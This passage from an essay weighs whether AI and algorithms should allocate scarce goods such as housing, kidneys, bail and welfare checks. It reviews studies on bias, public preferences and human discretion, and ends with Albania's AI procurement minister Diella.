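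The same test applies to the flat. Suppose councillors think that neither A's need nor B's gain makes a stronger claim. If the claims were exactly equal, raising B's forecast gain from 25 points to 26 would make B's claim stronger. Most councillors would probably say that one point changes nothing, but an optimiser that had scored the two households equally would now give B the flat.

Goodman's argument then runs as follows:

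1. Sometimes two options are on a par, so that neither is better and they are not equally good.
2. AI systems rank options by a single number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.
3. AI systems therefore can't represent options that are on a par.
4. A person can still choose rationally between such options by committing to one, and the commitment gives her a reason that she didn't have before.
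5. Some definitions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one before a machine can apply it.

A person who doesn't commit can "drift", which means going along with one option without standing behind it. A city drifts in this sense when it accepts its software's default. Goodman thinks drifting is dangerous when the stakes are high, and suspects that research on fair algorithms has had little effect because organisations don't want to commit to a definition of fairness.

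The argument is weakest when it moves from choosing desserts to defining fairness. Goodman's evidence is that definitions of fairness conflict, as Kleinberg and colleagues proved, but conflicting definitions need not be on a par, because one may be better for a given purpose. For example, equal false alarm rates seem to matter more in court than in a housing office. Ignorance is also harder to rule out with fairness. People know best what tastes good to them, but they can be wrong about what is fair to strangers, so two councillors who can't choose between need and gain may just not have worked out which matters more.

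A program also doesn't have to put everything on one scale. It can keep separate scores for need and gain, discard any option that scores worse than another on both, and leave people to choose among the rest. A language model's training does minimise a single number, but that number measures something like the model's error in predicting text, not how good it would be for A to get the flat. Such a model can still answer that two claims are on a par. So the argument works against an optimiser set to maximise one score, but much less well against AI systems in general.

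Still, if two claims are on a par, somebody has to commit to one of them after the calculations are done. Chang's account explains how a person's commitment gives that person a reason, but not why the council's commitment to need should give B a reason to accept a night in a shelter. The council's commitment could give her a reason only if the council has some authority over her, and the arguments about having a say and answering for the result are meant to explain where that authority comes from.

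### Politics, courts and central banks

Supporters of AI allocation can answer that much of the unfairness comes from politics. People without an address find it harder to vote, while homeowners who oppose a new shelter turn up at meetings. Governing parties can steer grants towards seats they might lose. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, cite research suggesting that American schools respond more to advantaged white parents than to others. If most residents dislike a group, giving everybody a say may worsen how that group is treated.

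Democracies already take some decisions away from politicians for reasons like these. A government that controlled interest rates would be tempted to cut them before an election, so many countries leave rates to an independent central bank. Constitutional courts strike down laws that majorities want. Voters don't elect central bankers, and few voters could follow the reasoning behind an interest rate or a constitutional judgment, yet most people don't regard these institutions as illegitimate. It is fair to ask why a city may not delegate its housing list to a machine that would be harder to lobby than a central bank or a court.

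The central bank is the easier case because it mostly fits the division between choosing a goal and pursuing it. In Britain, the elected government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the Bank's governor has to answer for it in an open letter to the chancellor explaining why. The division isn't perfect, because when the Bank raises rates it also helps savers and hurts borrowers.

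Courts are a more serious problem for the claim that voters must choose the values. Judges make value judgements that nobody made for them in advance when they decide whether a punishment is cruel or whether a law treats people equally. Anyone who thinks elected politicians must settle every such question would also have to object to constitutional courts.

But societies give judges power on certain conditions. Judges publish their reasons and live under the law they interpret. Higher courts can overrule them, and a legislature can often change the law, though changing a constitution is hard. Because there are many judges, one judge's odd views affect only some cases, while a single model could repeat a mistake in every case in the city.

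A council could impose most of these conditions on an AI system. It could authorise the system for a limited time, just as the emergency change to the US lung score lapses after a year unless the board acts. It could also require published reasons, let applicants appeal to a panel of people, and keep the power to reverse the arrangement. People would then control who or what chose the weights, even if they didn't choose every weight themselves. This position seems easier to defend than the claim that people must settle every question of value themselves. The process would still be quite political, because the same councillors who answer to homeowners would write the system's instructions.

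### Asking people for the weights

A designer who wants the values to come from the public has to find out what the public values. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, did this for kidney exchanges, in which patients swap donors. A committee usually sets the priorities in such exchanges, often opaquely.

The researchers began by asking 100 people online to name four facts about patients that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty answers said it should consider age, and 10 said it should not. The figures were 53 and 5 for behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, 44 and 9 for other aspects of general health, and 18 and 5 for whether a patient had dependents. They kept the top three factors.

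Next they gave each fact two versions. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. That made eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94 per cent of his comparisons. The same patient with skin cancer in remission won 76.8 per cent, and the same patient with a heavy drinking habit and no cancer won 63.2 per cent, so heavy drinking reduced a young patient's support more than cancer did.

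The researchers then estimated a weight for each kind of patient from these choices. A standard way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which looks for the weights that best fit the formula

chance that people choose patient *i* over patient *j* = *wᵢ* / (*wᵢ* + *wⱼ*)

For example, if one patient has a weight of 4 and another a weight of 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first patient 80 per cent of the time.

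Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to break ties. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the other pairs, but not both. The type A patient and one type B patient will get kidneys, and the weights determine which type B patient. If the exchange could arrange either two transplants or three, it would always arrange three, whoever the patients were.

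In simulations, the exact weights made little difference as long as the order of the patients stayed the same. But patients whose blood type and donor made them hard to match had a much better or much worse chance than they would have had without priorities, depending on their rank.

The public supplied the weights, but the researchers made several other value judgements. They put the number of transplants ahead of everything else, dropped dependents from the list, and chose 30 and 70 as the ages. They also used age as an example in their first question, which they admit probably led more people to mention it. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a demonstration and say a real exchange would have to involve doctors, policymakers and patients.

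### Training a rule on votes

People may find it easier to judge a rule by living under it than to say what weights it should have. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a rule that people would vote for. Groups of four played an investment game in which each player started with a different amount of money, kept some of it and put the rest into a common fund. The fund grew, and a rule determined how much each player got back.

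Like the pool's manager, this AI practised on virtual players that imitated people, but it adjusted its rule to win their votes. New groups of people then played under both the AI's rule and rules designed by people, and most preferred the AI's.

According to the University of Exeter (2022), where one of the researchers works, the winning rule paid players in proportion to the share of their starting coins they contributed, not the number of coins. Suppose one player has 10 coins and puts in 5, another has 4 and puts in all of them, and the 9 coins grow to 15. A rule based on the number of coins would return 8.3 to the richer player and 6.7 to the poorer one. A rule based on share would return 5 and 10, because the richer player gave half and the poorer one gave everything. The winning rule therefore makes up for unequal starts but gives little to people who could contribute and don't.

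Nobody had told the AI to pursue either of those things. It learned to do so because it was trained to win votes. If three players in each group had liked taking money from the fourth, a system trained to win majorities would have learned to do that. *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a review of this kind of research, identifies two related difficulties: modelling people's preferences accurately and serving a group whose members want different things. Voting also suited the game better than it would suit a housing office, because all four players took part and felt the effects of the rule, whereas most of a city's voters will never apply for supported housing.

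### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

One way to stop people from voting for their own advantage is to keep them from knowing which choice would benefit them. Rawls proposed that fair principles for a society are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this into an experiment in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). Across five studies, 2,508 people played a game about harvesting trees, in which some players had dense fields and others had sparse ones. An AI assistant could either maximise the total harvest, which meant working mostly in the dense fields, or help the players who were worst off. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose which principle the assistant would follow,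 and others did not.

Participants who didn't know their position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did. They were also more likely to mention fairness when explaining their choice. Differences in politics or willingness to take risks did not account for the result. When they later learned which field they had, they were more likely than the others to stick to their original choice, even if changing it would have benefited them.

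People behind the veil could still choose different rules. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that someone with an equal chance of being anyone should want the highest average. In the earlier example, three people received 16, 9 and 1 units under Allocation A and 6, 5 and 5 under Allocation C. The averages are 8.7 and 5.3, so Harsanyi's chooser would pick Allocation A, while Rawls's would pick Allocation C to avoid ending up with 1 unit. The experiment shows which option people tend to prefer when they have only two and don't know their place, but it can't show that their preference is right. A councillor who has always had a home would also need some idea of what person A's life is like, which she wouldn't get just by forgetting her own position.

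All these methods assume that people already have values for a designer to find. Goodman cites psychologists who think that people often construct their preferences while answering, so two equivalent ways of asking can produce different answers. The St. Louis participants, who leaned towards the lower-risk household after seeing a forecast, seem to have similarly constructed their preferences as they answered.

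### Whether public preference makes a rule just

Persad (2017) argues in *Public Preferences About Fairness and the Ethics of Allocating Scarce Medical Interventions* that even if a city overcame these problems and knew exactly what its residents want, it still would not know what is just. A survey can establish what people think the city should do, but not whether they are right.

Persad gives two reasons to reject the idea that popular approval makes a rule right. First, it would mean that a society could never be mistaken about its values. When slavery was legal in the United States, many people would have said that enslaved people should not receive scarce medical treatment, and they would have been wrong. Second, someone answering a survey about whether a young patient should come before an old one thinks about the patients, not about what everyone else believes. If moral reasoning is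 the right way for her to reach an answer, it is odd for a city to treat a count of such answers as what makes a rule right.

Asking experts to choose the values instead doesn't help. Surgeons know more than the public about organ rejection, but their training gives them no special authority on questions of value, such as how to weigh one patient's life against another's.

In the kidney survey, most participants thought race was not an acceptable reason to prioritise patients, so the researchers left it out. That was the right result, but the same method would have included race if the participants had been more prejudiced. A city that collects its values from the public therefore needs some limits that no survey can change, and it will have to defend those limits with arguments.

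Persad does not think that only one rule is ethically acceptable, though. He and two colleagues favour a system that aims to save the most lives and the most years of life, while giving priority to younger people, especially adolescents. He grants that it would also be reasonable to give young children higher priority, or to put more weight on years of life. But he considers other popular principles unreasonable. For example, he rejects treating the sickest first when the shortage is permanent, because people who are less sick now may never get their turn.

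This suggests using argument to rule out some rules, such as those that favour a race or the highest bidder, and then letting the public vote on the reasonable ones that remain. A fair vote can also make a rule legitimate, meaning that the city had the right to adopt it, even if the rule is unjust. If residents chose need over gain in such a vote, B has a reason to put up with the result while she campaigns against it. But people disagree about which rules are reasonable. For instance, Persad's objection to treating the sickest first might count against most US homelessness services, since their shortage is also lasting.

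### Whether people accept an algorithm's decisions

People might approve of a rule's values and still not want a machine to apply it. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) had participants, nearly all of them students in Hamburg, earn tokens by winning a coin toss, counting zeros in a grid and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. These tasks stood for luck, effort and talent. The participants were then paired, and each was asked whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. The person was a stranger with nothing to gain who had been told to decide fairly. The algorithm drew on the views of 506 people in Britain and Germany about what was fair.

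Participants chose the algorithm over a human allocator 63.25 per cent of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to choose it for its impartiality, so in some sessions they gave the human a possible reason to favour some participants by revealing which of two paintings each participant preferred. The algorithm was chosen 63.89 per cent of the time in those sessions, practically the same. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were somewhat more likely to want a human.

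After seeing the results, though, participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale, even when the researchers controlled for the decision itself. The difference was small and only borderline significant. In an analysis that included extra sessions where nobody could choose the allocator, it was half as large and could easily have been due to chance. In an earlier working paper, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) had written in summary that participants found the decisions equally fair but were less satisfied with those made by the AI.

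Inconsistency mattered far more. People accepted decisions that didn't match their own ideal, as long as those decisions followed a recognisable principle, such as splitting everything equally or splitting only what came from luck. When a decision followed no such principle, for instance by splitting tokens earned by effort but not those won by luck, its fairness rating fell by nearly 1.4 points. The algorithm made inconsistent decisions 13 per cent of the time, and the human allocators 3 per cent.

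The algorithm made these mistakes because it treated the public's views as probabilities and made separate random choices for effort, luck and talent. If about 76 per cent of the survey's respondents would leave a certain difference in effort tokens alone, the algorithm had about a 76 per cent chance of doing so. A decision could therefore combine parts that many people had endorsed into a whole that hardly anyone would defend. The same could happen to a city that ran separate polls on how much illness, children and waiting time should count, and then combined the results.

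### What parents think of algorithms and lotteries

Johnson and Zhang asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about a school district that had too few tutors. The district was considering an algorithm that predicted which students would have to repeat ninth grade. Each respondent compared it with one of four existing methods, which all took some account of family finances and school results. Among the 4,378 respondents who were or had been parents, 81 per cent thought the algorithm was fairer than a weighted lottery and 61 per cent thought it fairer than a simple rule. Only about 55 per cent thought it was fairer than a school counsellor's judgement or requests from parents.

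Lotteries were unpopular with every group. Scholars often recommend them because they leave no room for favouritism, but parents thought they wasted tutors. One wrote that a lottery "may miss a student that really needs it". This is a good objection to drawing lots among students whose needs differ, but not to a lottery between two households with equally strong claims. A city that wanted to use the second kind would probably have to explain the difference.

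Parents disagreed much more about whether an impersonal method was good. Of those with a college degree, 70 per cent thought the algorithm was fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40 per cent of those with at most a high school education. So did 62 per cent of liberals and 32 per cent of conservatives. Supporters of the algorithm said that some of the neediest children have no parent asking for help, while opponents said that parents and counsellors know things about a child that are missing from the data. Research suggests that requests from parents favour better-off families, so the less educated parents were often defending a method that probably works against them. They may have misjudged their interests or cared more about being heard.

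Respondents then read that the algorithm had no records from students' previous districts, so it wrongly rated children who moved often, many of them from poorer families, as low-need. At first, 63 per cent of parents had called the algorithm fairer, but only 43 per cent now wanted the district to use it. Among its original supporters, 44 per cent of those with a high school education or less, the group most likely to suffer from the fault, turned against it, compared with 34 per cent of college graduates. Parents heard nothing about the faults of the other methods, so the survey probably overstates how much support would have fallen in a fair comparison.

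### Why the answers differ

Other surveys seem to show the opposite. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) asked representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. Strong majorities in every country preferred a human to an algorithm.

Who the human was partly explains this. In Hamburg, the alternative to the algorithm was a single stranger who saw only the numbers, so participants were choosing between one person's idea of fairness and the views of several hundred people. Those several hundred views may have appealed to them more than the machine did. Support for the algorithm was lower when the alternative was a school counsellor, who knows the child. A doctor deciding on a risky treatment has expertise and a patient in front of her.

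People's preferences also depend on what they know about the algorithm. The Living Library, a website that collects research on governance, summarises surveys in which a short description of an algorithm's data changed many people's answers, though at least a third preferred the same decision-maker, human or algorithm, whatever they read. Chugunova and Luhan's participants knew where the algorithm's idea of fairness came from before they chose. They were also playing for a few euros, and people who are happy to let software divide a small prize may not want it to decide whether they get an operation.

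People's answers also depend on whether they are asked before a decision, when they can judge only the kind of allocator they will get, or afterwards, when they can see what it did to them. Both the Hamburg experiment and the survey of parents were done before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Far fewer people at that time had used an AI that could explain itself in conversation, so the percentages are a poor guide to what people would say now. The objections to inconsistency and missing information, however, don't depend on the technology.

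A city that asked its residents whether they wanted "AI" to allocate its flats would learn very little unless it told them what the system would aim for, what it would know about each household, and who would decide if the system didn't. A might prefer almost any software to a caseworker who remembers him shouting at the intake desk. B might too, until she found out that the form had no place to mention the man across the street.

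## How formulas and algorithms have allocated in practice

Most people in those surveys were judging algorithms they had only read about. Courts, hospitals and governments have used formulas and models in practice, and researchers have compared some of them with the people or rules they replaced. The results depend on what the researchers counted as success.

### Bail in New York City

American judges often have a few minutes to decide whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Jail is an unusual thing to allocate because nobody wants it, but these decisions are a good test of prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a model on several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The model predicted who would fail to appear in court, which was the only risk judges were supposed to consider under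 New York law. It used the charge and the defendant's record and age, but not race or sex.

The model is hard to test against judges because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100, and a strict judge releases 80 out of 100. The researchers know how all 90 defendants released by the lenient judge behaved. They remove the ten with the highest risk predicted by the model, as if those ten had been jailed, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 released by the strict judge. If the model's group misses fewer court dates, the model's selection was better than the strict judge's.

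In the simulations, the model could cut missed court dates by about 25 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges had, or jail about 42 per cent fewer people with no more missed dates. It could do this while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results in national data.

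Unlike the model, judges see the defendant, which should give them an advantage. To find out why it didn't, the researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges were treating noise as signal. Two of the researchers, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, later identified some of that noise. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), they report that judges in a North Carolina county were less likely to jail defendants whose mug shots looked well groomed or full in the face. This weakens the case for relying on a caseworker's unease, since a judge who jails a scruffy man may well believe he has noticed something about him.

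Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, and seem to have made more use of relevant facts it lacked and reacted less to striking events.

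Risk scores achieved less in real courts than in the simulations. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consult one. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences rose slightly. Kentucky's score was cruder than the New York model, and judges could ignore it. In 2020, New York ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, so many of the decisions in the New York study no longer arise there.

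The model's advantage was in forecasting missed court dates. A judge may also care that a defendant will lose her job if she spends a month in jail, and the comparison does not account for that. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a prediction is useful only to people who understand how it connects to the decision and what the decision is meant to achieve.

### Finding poor people in Togo and Indonesia

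In April 2020 the government of Togo began sending cash to people who had lost income in the pandemic. It had no register of poor households, so it started with informal workers in and around the capital, identified by the occupation on their voter records. Occupation was little help in choosing recipients in the countryside, where most people farm. Emily Aiken and colleagues helped the government and the charity GiveDirectly use phone records to find the rural poor, and reported the results in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

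Researchers surveyed several thousand phone subscribers about their living standards and trained a model to predict the answers from patterns in calls, texts and data use. Then they applied it to the other subscribers in the 100 poorest districts. People registered by phone, and those the model estimated were living on less than $1.25 a day received money by phone.

The comparison measured how many of the poorest people each method would miss. The phone model missed 4 to 21 per cent fewer than the geographic rules the government was considering, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. It missed 9 to 35 per cent more than a full register of households would have, but Togo had no register and couldn't have compiled one during the pandemic. The phone model was the best option available, although it still missed about half of the people it was meant to find and couldn't identify anyone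 without a phone.

In a later experiment, Aiken and colleagues compared people who had received the cash with similar people who had not. Recipients reported better food security and mental health in a survey, but the researchers couldn't find the same improvement in the phone records. A model that can use these records to tell a poor farmer from a richer one may not detect when the poor farmer's life gets better or worse. This matters a good deal if the aid is meant to respond to a crisis.

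Vivi Alatas and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, tested an older and simpler kind of formula against human judgement in Indonesia. They randomly assigned 640 villages to three ways of choosing who would get a small cash payment. In the first, government staff recorded nearly fifty facts about each household, such as what its floor was made of and whether it owned a motorbike, and a formula used these to estimate its spending. In the second, villagers met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. The third combined the two by using the formula to check the households that villagers had ranked lowest.

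The formula was slightly more accurate than the meetings at identifying who was living on less than $2 a day. It misclassified about 30 per cent of households, compared with about 33 per cent for the meetings. The researchers calculated that a typical aid programme would reduce poverty by about the same amount with either method. However, the villagers were much happier with the meetings and made fewer complaints about the resulting lists.

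The researchers invited only local leaders to some of the meetings, and found no sign that leaders had steered the money to their relatives. Tiredness explains part of the difference, since villagers ranked households less accurately as the meeting went on. But the main reason seems to be that villagers had a different idea of poverty. They took account of a household's ability to earn, so a widow could rank as poorer than a neighbour who spent the same amount each month. Their rankings were also closer than the formula's to how well off people considered themselves.

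The formula was more accurate about spending, but the villagers' rankings better matched their own idea of poverty. Calling the villagers' 33 per cent an error rate assumes that the government's definition is the right one. That assumption may be reasonable, because a national programme has to compare households in different villages, which no village meeting can do. Meetings also depend on neighbours knowing one another, so the 2012 result is much less informative about a city like St. Louis, where few residents could rank everybody in a homeless shelter.

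Alatas and colleagues later tried asking people to apply. *Self-Targeting* (2016) reports that recipients were substantially poorer when households had to travel to take the asset test than when officials enrolled them automatically. Richer households mostly didn't apply. The test was the same in both cases, and the improvement came from information that only the households had.

### When cost stands in for need

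Every system so far has used a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the allocator cares about. The Indonesian formula used floors and motorbikes to estimate spending, and spending stood in for poverty. A proxy can fail at either step, but failure at the second is harder to see because the model may still predict its target well.

The best-documented example comes from American health care. Many hospitals run programmes that give extra nurses and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial software to choose the patients. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores that one widely used program had given nearly 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients whose scores were in the top 3 per cent automatically qualified for the extra care.

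The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, and insurers have good records of costs. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But at the same level of illness, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year, partly because they had poorer access to it and perhaps partly because they had less reason to trust doctors. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

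The researchers estimated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify automatically, the Black share of those who qualified would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The program had few faults as a predictor of costs, but it was badly biased when judged by patients' need. Checking its accuracy for each race would not have revealed this bias, because the fault lay in its designers' choice to predict costs.

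The problem was also fairly easy to fix. The researchers trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers shared their findings with the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own national data. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the gap in chronic conditions by 84 per cent.

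Doctors at the hospital could also add patients who scored below the automatic threshold, but their choices corrected only a small part of the bias. Changing one line of the software's specification would have corrected far more. In 2024 a federal rule began to make American health providers responsible for looking for discrimination in the decision tools they use, but to find this fault a provider would still have to compare the scores with something other than costs.

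I don't think this means designers should just predict illness instead. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, and it counts mild asthma the same as heart failure. It also measures need rather than benefit, and the programme's purpose may be to help the patients who will benefit most from a nurse's attention. The hospital could have identified those patients only by trying the programme on some patients and comparing them with others who did not receive it.

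### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam knew about the risk of bias from the start, unlike Obermeyer's hospital, which had bought its program without knowing it was biased. Dutch tax officials had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of childcare-benefit fraud, and the scandal brought down the national government in 2021. So when Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate, it did much of what critics of such systems recommend. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, reconstructs the project.

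The city chose a type of model that people could inspect and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out nationality, gender and age. It hired outside reviewers and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, whose members opposed the whole idea. It also tested the model for bias. Its main standard was that the model should not wrongly flag one group more often than another.

The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch people, and men more often than women, although nobody had given it applicants' nationality or gender. The developers changed how much each group's examples counted in training, and most of the gap disappeared in tests on past cases. But when Amsterdam tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved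 investigation, and the city abandoned it.

Critics of AI allocation can point out that a well-funded city with good intentions couldn't make the model fair even by its own chosen standard. Reweighting corrects the averages in old data but doesn't guarantee fairness to new applicants, who may differ from earlier ones. Supporters can reply that the testing worked. Amsterdam found the fault within months because it had defined wrongful flags in advance and could count them, and it lost little by stopping because the caseworkers were still there. Both points seem right to me, but the second depends on a city being willing to stop. The failure shows that a model that is fair on past cases has to be checked again on new ones, though one failed model from 2023 doesn't show that a better one is impossible.

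The tests also couldn't show what the model should be used to find. It flagged applicants who might get too much money. A city could use the same records to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't claimed it, and an innocent person would then get an unnecessary letter after a mistake instead of being investigated.

### The homelessness score and the caseworkers before it

The VI-SPDAT questionnaire gave single adults a score of up to 17 points based on mostly yes-or-no questions, without using machine learning. Usually, people with 8 or more points qualified for an assessment for permanent supportive housing, people with 4 to 7 for a shorter period of help with rent, and people with fewer for neither. The questionnaire was quick and cheap. It also helped cities show the federal government that they had a common process for ranking people by vulnerability, which it had begun to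 require.

It had two serious weaknesses. It relied on people telling a stranger about drug use, violence, mental illness and sex work, often at their first meeting, and those who kept quiet lost points. The score also wasn't very reliable, as Molly Brown and colleagues (2018) found that people could get noticeably different scores when they answered the questions again. If A scores 9 on Monday and 7 on Thursday, the formula has scored his answers correctly both times, but his place in the queue depends on which day he met the interviewer. Replacing caseworkers with a fixed formula does not remove inconsistency in people's answers.

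Pokharel and colleagues also cite research that found bias against particular groups. Courtney Cronley (2022), for instance, found that white people tended to score higher than Black people and so moved up the queue. One likely explanation is that the questions covered problems that white respondents were more likely to have or more willing to report. In December 2020 OrgCode, the consultancy that had helped create the questionnaire, announced plans to phase it out, and many cities have since looked for replacements.

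The St. Louis records partly show whether using a formula was an improvement, because they cover years when caseworkers had none. To study what caseworkers did when they departed from their own habits, Pokharel and colleagues compared the placements with short rules like the earlier one about income and age. Of 12,546 placements, 9,481 matched the rules and 3,065 did not. They treated the mismatches as discretion and looked closely at two groups: 688 households that the rules would have sent to an emergency shelter but that caseworkers placed in transitional housing, the more intensive option, and 749 that the rules would have sent to transitional housing but that caseworkers placed in a shelter.

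The researchers gave each household a vulnerability score modelled on the VI-SPDAT. They also estimated each household's gain, which is how much transitional housing would lower its risk of returning to homelessness compared with a shelter. They then compared each group's average with the averages of 1,000 random groups of the same size, drawn from households that the rules had predicted would get the same placement.

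The 688 households that caseworkers had moved up stood to gain significantly more than the random groups, but the 749 they had moved down did not lose significantly more. Caseworkers had no forecasts to consult, so they seem to have recognised from experience who would benefit. They departed from the usual placement mostly for less vulnerable households, and kept to it for the most vulnerable.

This result isn't directly comparable to the bail result, where most judges made things worse by overriding the algorithm, because the two studies used different benchmarks. The judges departed from an algorithm built to predict outcomes, while the caseworkers departed from a summary of their own habits. The result therefore shows that the caseworkers improved on their own rules of thumb, but not whether they would have beaten a good forecast. The gains are also estimates from a model, because nobody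 can observe the same household in both kinds of housing. And some of what the researchers counted as discretion may have been practical circumstance, such as a building having a free bed that night.

Even if the caseworkers were as skilful as they appear, whether the VI-SPDAT made allocation worse depends on the city's goal. A city that ranked strictly by vulnerability would have left many of those 688 households near the bottom of its list. The city lost something by taking that choice away from caseworkers if it wants the greatest gain, but if it wants to put the neediest first, the caseworkers had been departing from that priority.

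Letting workers override a score doesn't always preserve their judgement either. Pokharel and colleagues describe a 2022 study of child-welfare workers who used a risk-scoring tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The workers often thought the tool was predicting something other than what they were trying to prevent, and used what they knew about the families to make up for its gaps. But they also felt pressure from their organisation to follow the score, and sometimes did so against their better judgement.

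### Albania's AI minister

Public tenders, which allocate money among companies, seem an easy case for a machine because almost everyone agrees that bribery is wrong. On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and take charge of public procurement. Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella was to assess each bid independently and objectively, and Rama promised "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption".

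It was never clear what powers came with the title. DW reported that Rama himself was directly responsible for the virtual minister. *Government by AI* (2025), from the anti-corruption research centre U4, pointed out that nobody knew how much Diella could do or who would have to explain its decisions. It also warned that bidders might query such a system until they worked out how to write a winning application, and that officials might then trust the result because a computer had produced it.

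Albanian law gives AI a smaller role in procurement than was promised. Brojka (2026) explains in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* that amendments passed in 2024 allow AI to help draft requests for proposals, support electronic auctions, pause and restart tenders when someone complains, and monitor contracts. The amendments don't specify which institution is liable if the system goes wrong. Brojka also understood that the government would buy a different AI system for procurement, and considered the talk of Diella's role close to public relations.

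Official statements about when AI would start work on tenders are hard to reconcile. The Media and Information Agency's undated notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the target as autumn "of next year", which means autumn 2026 if the government issued it in 2025 and autumn 2027 if in 2026. On 7 October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the work was in its final stages and she expected a start that autumn, according to Koha Jonë's *Ibrahimaj* (2026).

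Rama then presented a new model for centralised purchasing, on 17 November going by the date of Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, quotes him as saying that Albania was now ready to start building the new electronic system. A system still unbuilt in mid-November is unlikely to be evaluating bids by the end of autumn, so Ibrahimaj can at most have meant a smaller first step.

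In that speech Rama described Diella's work almost entirely in the future tense. He said it will use more than 40 public registers to assemble a virtual file on every business, so that companies no longer have to collect certificates before they bid. It will also supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of offers. The agency's summary adds that people will still make the decisions. 24 Orë's *Rama* reports that he wants AI to carry out the entire procurement process, which is compatible with the agency's summary only if people still sign off on what the software proposes. As of late 2026, people award Albania's tenders, and there is no record of Diella's decisions to compare with theirs.

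Prosecutors have been investigating the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which built Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), drawing on the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They have charged the director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. In August 2026 none of the accused had yet been indicted. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. In November, Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) reported further charges against a former head of the state intelligence service.

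These are allegations, and they say nothing about how well the software works, but they concern the people who control it.

Albania had also made progress on some measures without AI. Rama said in the same speech that contracts negotiated directly, without open competition, had fallen from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year, and that only 23 per cent of contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3 per cent in the European Union. If those figures are right, ordinary changes to the rules removed a great deal of unchecked discretion. But the figures measure only the appearance of competition, and a rigged tender can have several bidders and no outstanding complaints. According to Tirana Times, prosecutors allege that some companies took part in AKSHI tenders only as a sham, and that suspects used threats and violence to make rivals withdraw their appeals.

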